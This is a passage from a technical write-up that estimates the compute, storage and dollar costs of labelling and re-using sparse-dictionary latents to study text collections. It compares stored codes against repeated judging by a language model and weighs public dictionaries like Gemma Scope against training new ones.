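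Labelling also requires examples, and rare latents have few. Paulo and colleagues collected theirs from 10 million tokens, which would take half an hour of model time in the worked budget. In a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of latents per layer were active fewer than 200 times in that sample, and 15% were never active. Using text closer to the dictionary's training data reduced these shares to 15% and 1%. A researcher who has already encoded a billion tokens can take examples from those codes with little extra computation, but one who has only a new dictionary may have to run the model on much more text.

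Passage latents need longer examples than the 32 tokens Paulo and colleagues used. They warn that longer examples would mean showing fewer of them or paying for a stronger model. With 40 examples of 128 tokens, the language model would read four times as much text, so the cost for 65,536 latents might rise from $13 to about $50, still much less than the cost of checking the labels.

### Re-using codes or asking a language model

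A researcher could instead have a language model read the texts to answer a question. This is often cheaper for a single question, but the model has to read the texts again for each new one. With stored codes, the researcher can answer many questions after a single reading.

Suppose the collection has $T$ tokens, and reading and encoding take $r$ operations per token. A second language model, the judge, takes $c$ operations per token. The researcher has $Q$ questions, and the judge checks each answer from the codes on a sample of $V$ tokens. With a ready-made dictionary, the codes need less computation when

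$$T r + Q V c < Q T c$$

Using the codes takes one reading of the collection plus a small check for each question, while using the judge alone takes a full reading for each question. Suppose the reader has 70 billion parameters, the judge has 9 billion, and each check covers 1% of the text. Reading and encoding then take about 141 billion operations per token and judging takes 18 billion, so the codes require less total computation from the eighth question onward. If the reader and judge both have 9 billion parameters, the codes require less from the second question onward.

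The result depends heavily on how much the judge has to read to check each answer. If it has to reread the whole collection every time, $V$ equals $T$ and the codes cannot save anything. Jiang and colleagues report a two- to eight-fold saving in tokens for generating hypotheses, but this doesn't include testing them, which requires a judge to read every response. Testing takes about as many tokens per hypothesis whichever method proposed it, so the saving on a whole study would be smaller.

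A researcher who knows all the questions in advance can put several in one prompt, so ten questions might cost little more than one. The language model can also answer questions for which the dictionary has no latent. Codes have the biggest advantage when new questions keep coming up, or when the researcher doesn't know what to ask.

### Where the large savings are

Running a smaller model saves far more computation than pooling earlier. An embedding model with 100 million parameters needs about 0.2 billion operations per token, so it could process the billion tokens in just over half an hour instead of 50 hours. Training a dictionary on its finished vectors would add very little computation. This is a good choice for sorting documents or finding features that predict an outcome, as HypotheSAEs does. But the codes then describe the embedding model, not the 9-billion-parameter one.

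Re-using a public dictionary matters most for small collections. In the worked budget, reading and encoding 10 million tokens takes about half an hour. Training a new dictionary on a billion tokens first would take about 59 hours, including the time to produce the activations. Both Gemma Scope releases are free to re-use with attribution. A public dictionary may come with labels, as Jiang and colleagues' did. But the researcher can only read a model that has a public dictionary, and has to accept any gaps left by the dictionary's training text.

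If no suitable dictionary exists, building a small one may be enough. Clavié and colleagues report that training runs for their search dictionaries took under two hours, and Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries for GPT-2 small in minutes.

Reading a single layer takes much less compute and storage than reading all of them. For a model with 32 layers, encoding one site in each layer would take about 17 billion operations per token, almost as many as running the model, and the token codes for a billion tokens would take up 16 TB. Researchers studying circuits rarely need to store that much, because they examine a few prompts closely. Most of their resources go to training and labelling dictionaries for all the layers. When someone searches a large collection with a public dictionary, nearly all the compute goes to running the reader model.

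Token codes for a whole collection are often not worth storing, because they may never be used. A researcher can keep the pooled vectors, use them to find interesting documents, and run the model again on only those documents. Recomputing the token codes for 1,000 documents of 500 tokens each would take about a minute and a half on the graphics card in the worked budget, while storing the codes for the whole collection would take 512 GB. Recomputing requires keeping the texts, any prompts that came before them, and the exact versions of the model and the token-level dictionary.
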